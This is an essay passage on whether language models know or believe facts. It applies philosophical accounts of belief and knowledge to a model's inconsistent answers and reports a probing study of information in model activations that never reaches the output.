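In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues against intellectualism, the view that people whose words and behaviour conflict believe what they say. Part of the view's appeal is that beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only states involved in language and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to qualify.

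Crystal wrote both its statement about anemometers and its answer, "C". A person can say one thing and do another, but a model that answers questions produces text in both cases. An intellectualist who concludes that Crystal believed its statement would need a further reason to count the statement as its real view and the answer as a slip.

On the opposing view, which *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* calls pragmatist, believing something requires acting accordingly. The paper argues that this view directs attention to what matters most, which is how people act and react in general. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a driver called Ben who reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed. Ben realises at once that he will need another route, but the next day he drives towards the bridge anyway. In Schwitzgebel's view, it is not quite right to say either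 that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. It is more careful to describe the situations in which Ben acts on the information and those in which he fails to.

A person may know something without believing it. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) gave university students short stories and asked either whether the main character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty students answered each version. For a story about Ben, 67% said that he knew a bridge was closed and 50% said that he believed it, a difference too small to be statistically significant by itself. The gap was larger for Kate, who had studied a date for an exam, panicked, and wrote the right year while thinking that she was guessing. In her case, 87% said that she knew the date and 37% said that she believed it.

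A blog post with the same title, *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, links these results to an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this view, knowing something is a capacity to get it right, which can fail on a particular occasion, and believing it is a tendency to act accordingly. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that Kate does have a belief, of the kind a person can hold without having it in mind. They report that people's judgements fit this reply when the question makes clear that it is asking about this kind of belief.

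If knowledge is a capacity, one wrong answer doesn't show that Crystal lacked it. On that view, Crystal knows the fact if Crystal usually gets it right when the question changes, for example when "air pressure" is not among the options. Calderon and colleagues applied much the same standard when they tested with different wordings and in both directions. InstructGPT copied the birth dates it gave from its input, so they aren't evidence of what it had learned in training.

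Two works apply these ideas directly to language models. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) starts from a simple definition, on which a model believes any statement to which it assigns high confidence. It also draws on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who counts any true belief as knowledge but holds that a belief has to cohere with related beliefs. Crystal may well have assigned high confidence to its statement, which would satisfy the simple definition, but its answer did not cohere with that statement, so Crystal would probably not meet the stricter one. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues, more sceptically, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences of words, and sentences that state facts have no special status for it.

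Schwitzgebel's advice about Ben also works for models, and it doesn't require settling any of this. We can report that a model states a fact when asked, answers some kinds of question consistently with it, and contradicts it on others. That description is more useful for predicting errors than saying whether the model knows the fact.

### Information inside a model that never reaches the text

A model may also hold relevant information that it never states. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) multi-step arithmetic problems. In some conversations they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, without telling the model.

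A linear probe on the models' activations separated the altered conversations from the unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error that were not in the probe's training examples, so the probe did not rely only on features specific to the types it was trained on. Yet none of the models without a reasoning mode expressed doubt in any of its 258 responses.

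The same probe did about as well as guessing at predicting which of the wrong values would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This estimate is less certain than the first because each model solved at most 31% of the unaltered problems, or fewer than 30, which left few right answers that a wrong value could change.

Goel and colleagues also had the models recalculate the altered value whenever the probe detected a problem. The probe then detected a problem in only 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but the answers did not improve. The signal the probe reads may therefore not have caused the errors. The researchers claim only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

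The word "knowing" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for its results. If knowledge is a capacity to get things right, the model must be able to use the information. The researchers could extract this information with a probe, but the models didn't mention it and, as far as the experiment shows, didn't use it to answer. The result also counts against simply replacing stated reasoning with probes as a source of explanations, because this probe detected almost every wrong value in the conversation but didn't indicate whether the final answer would be wrong.
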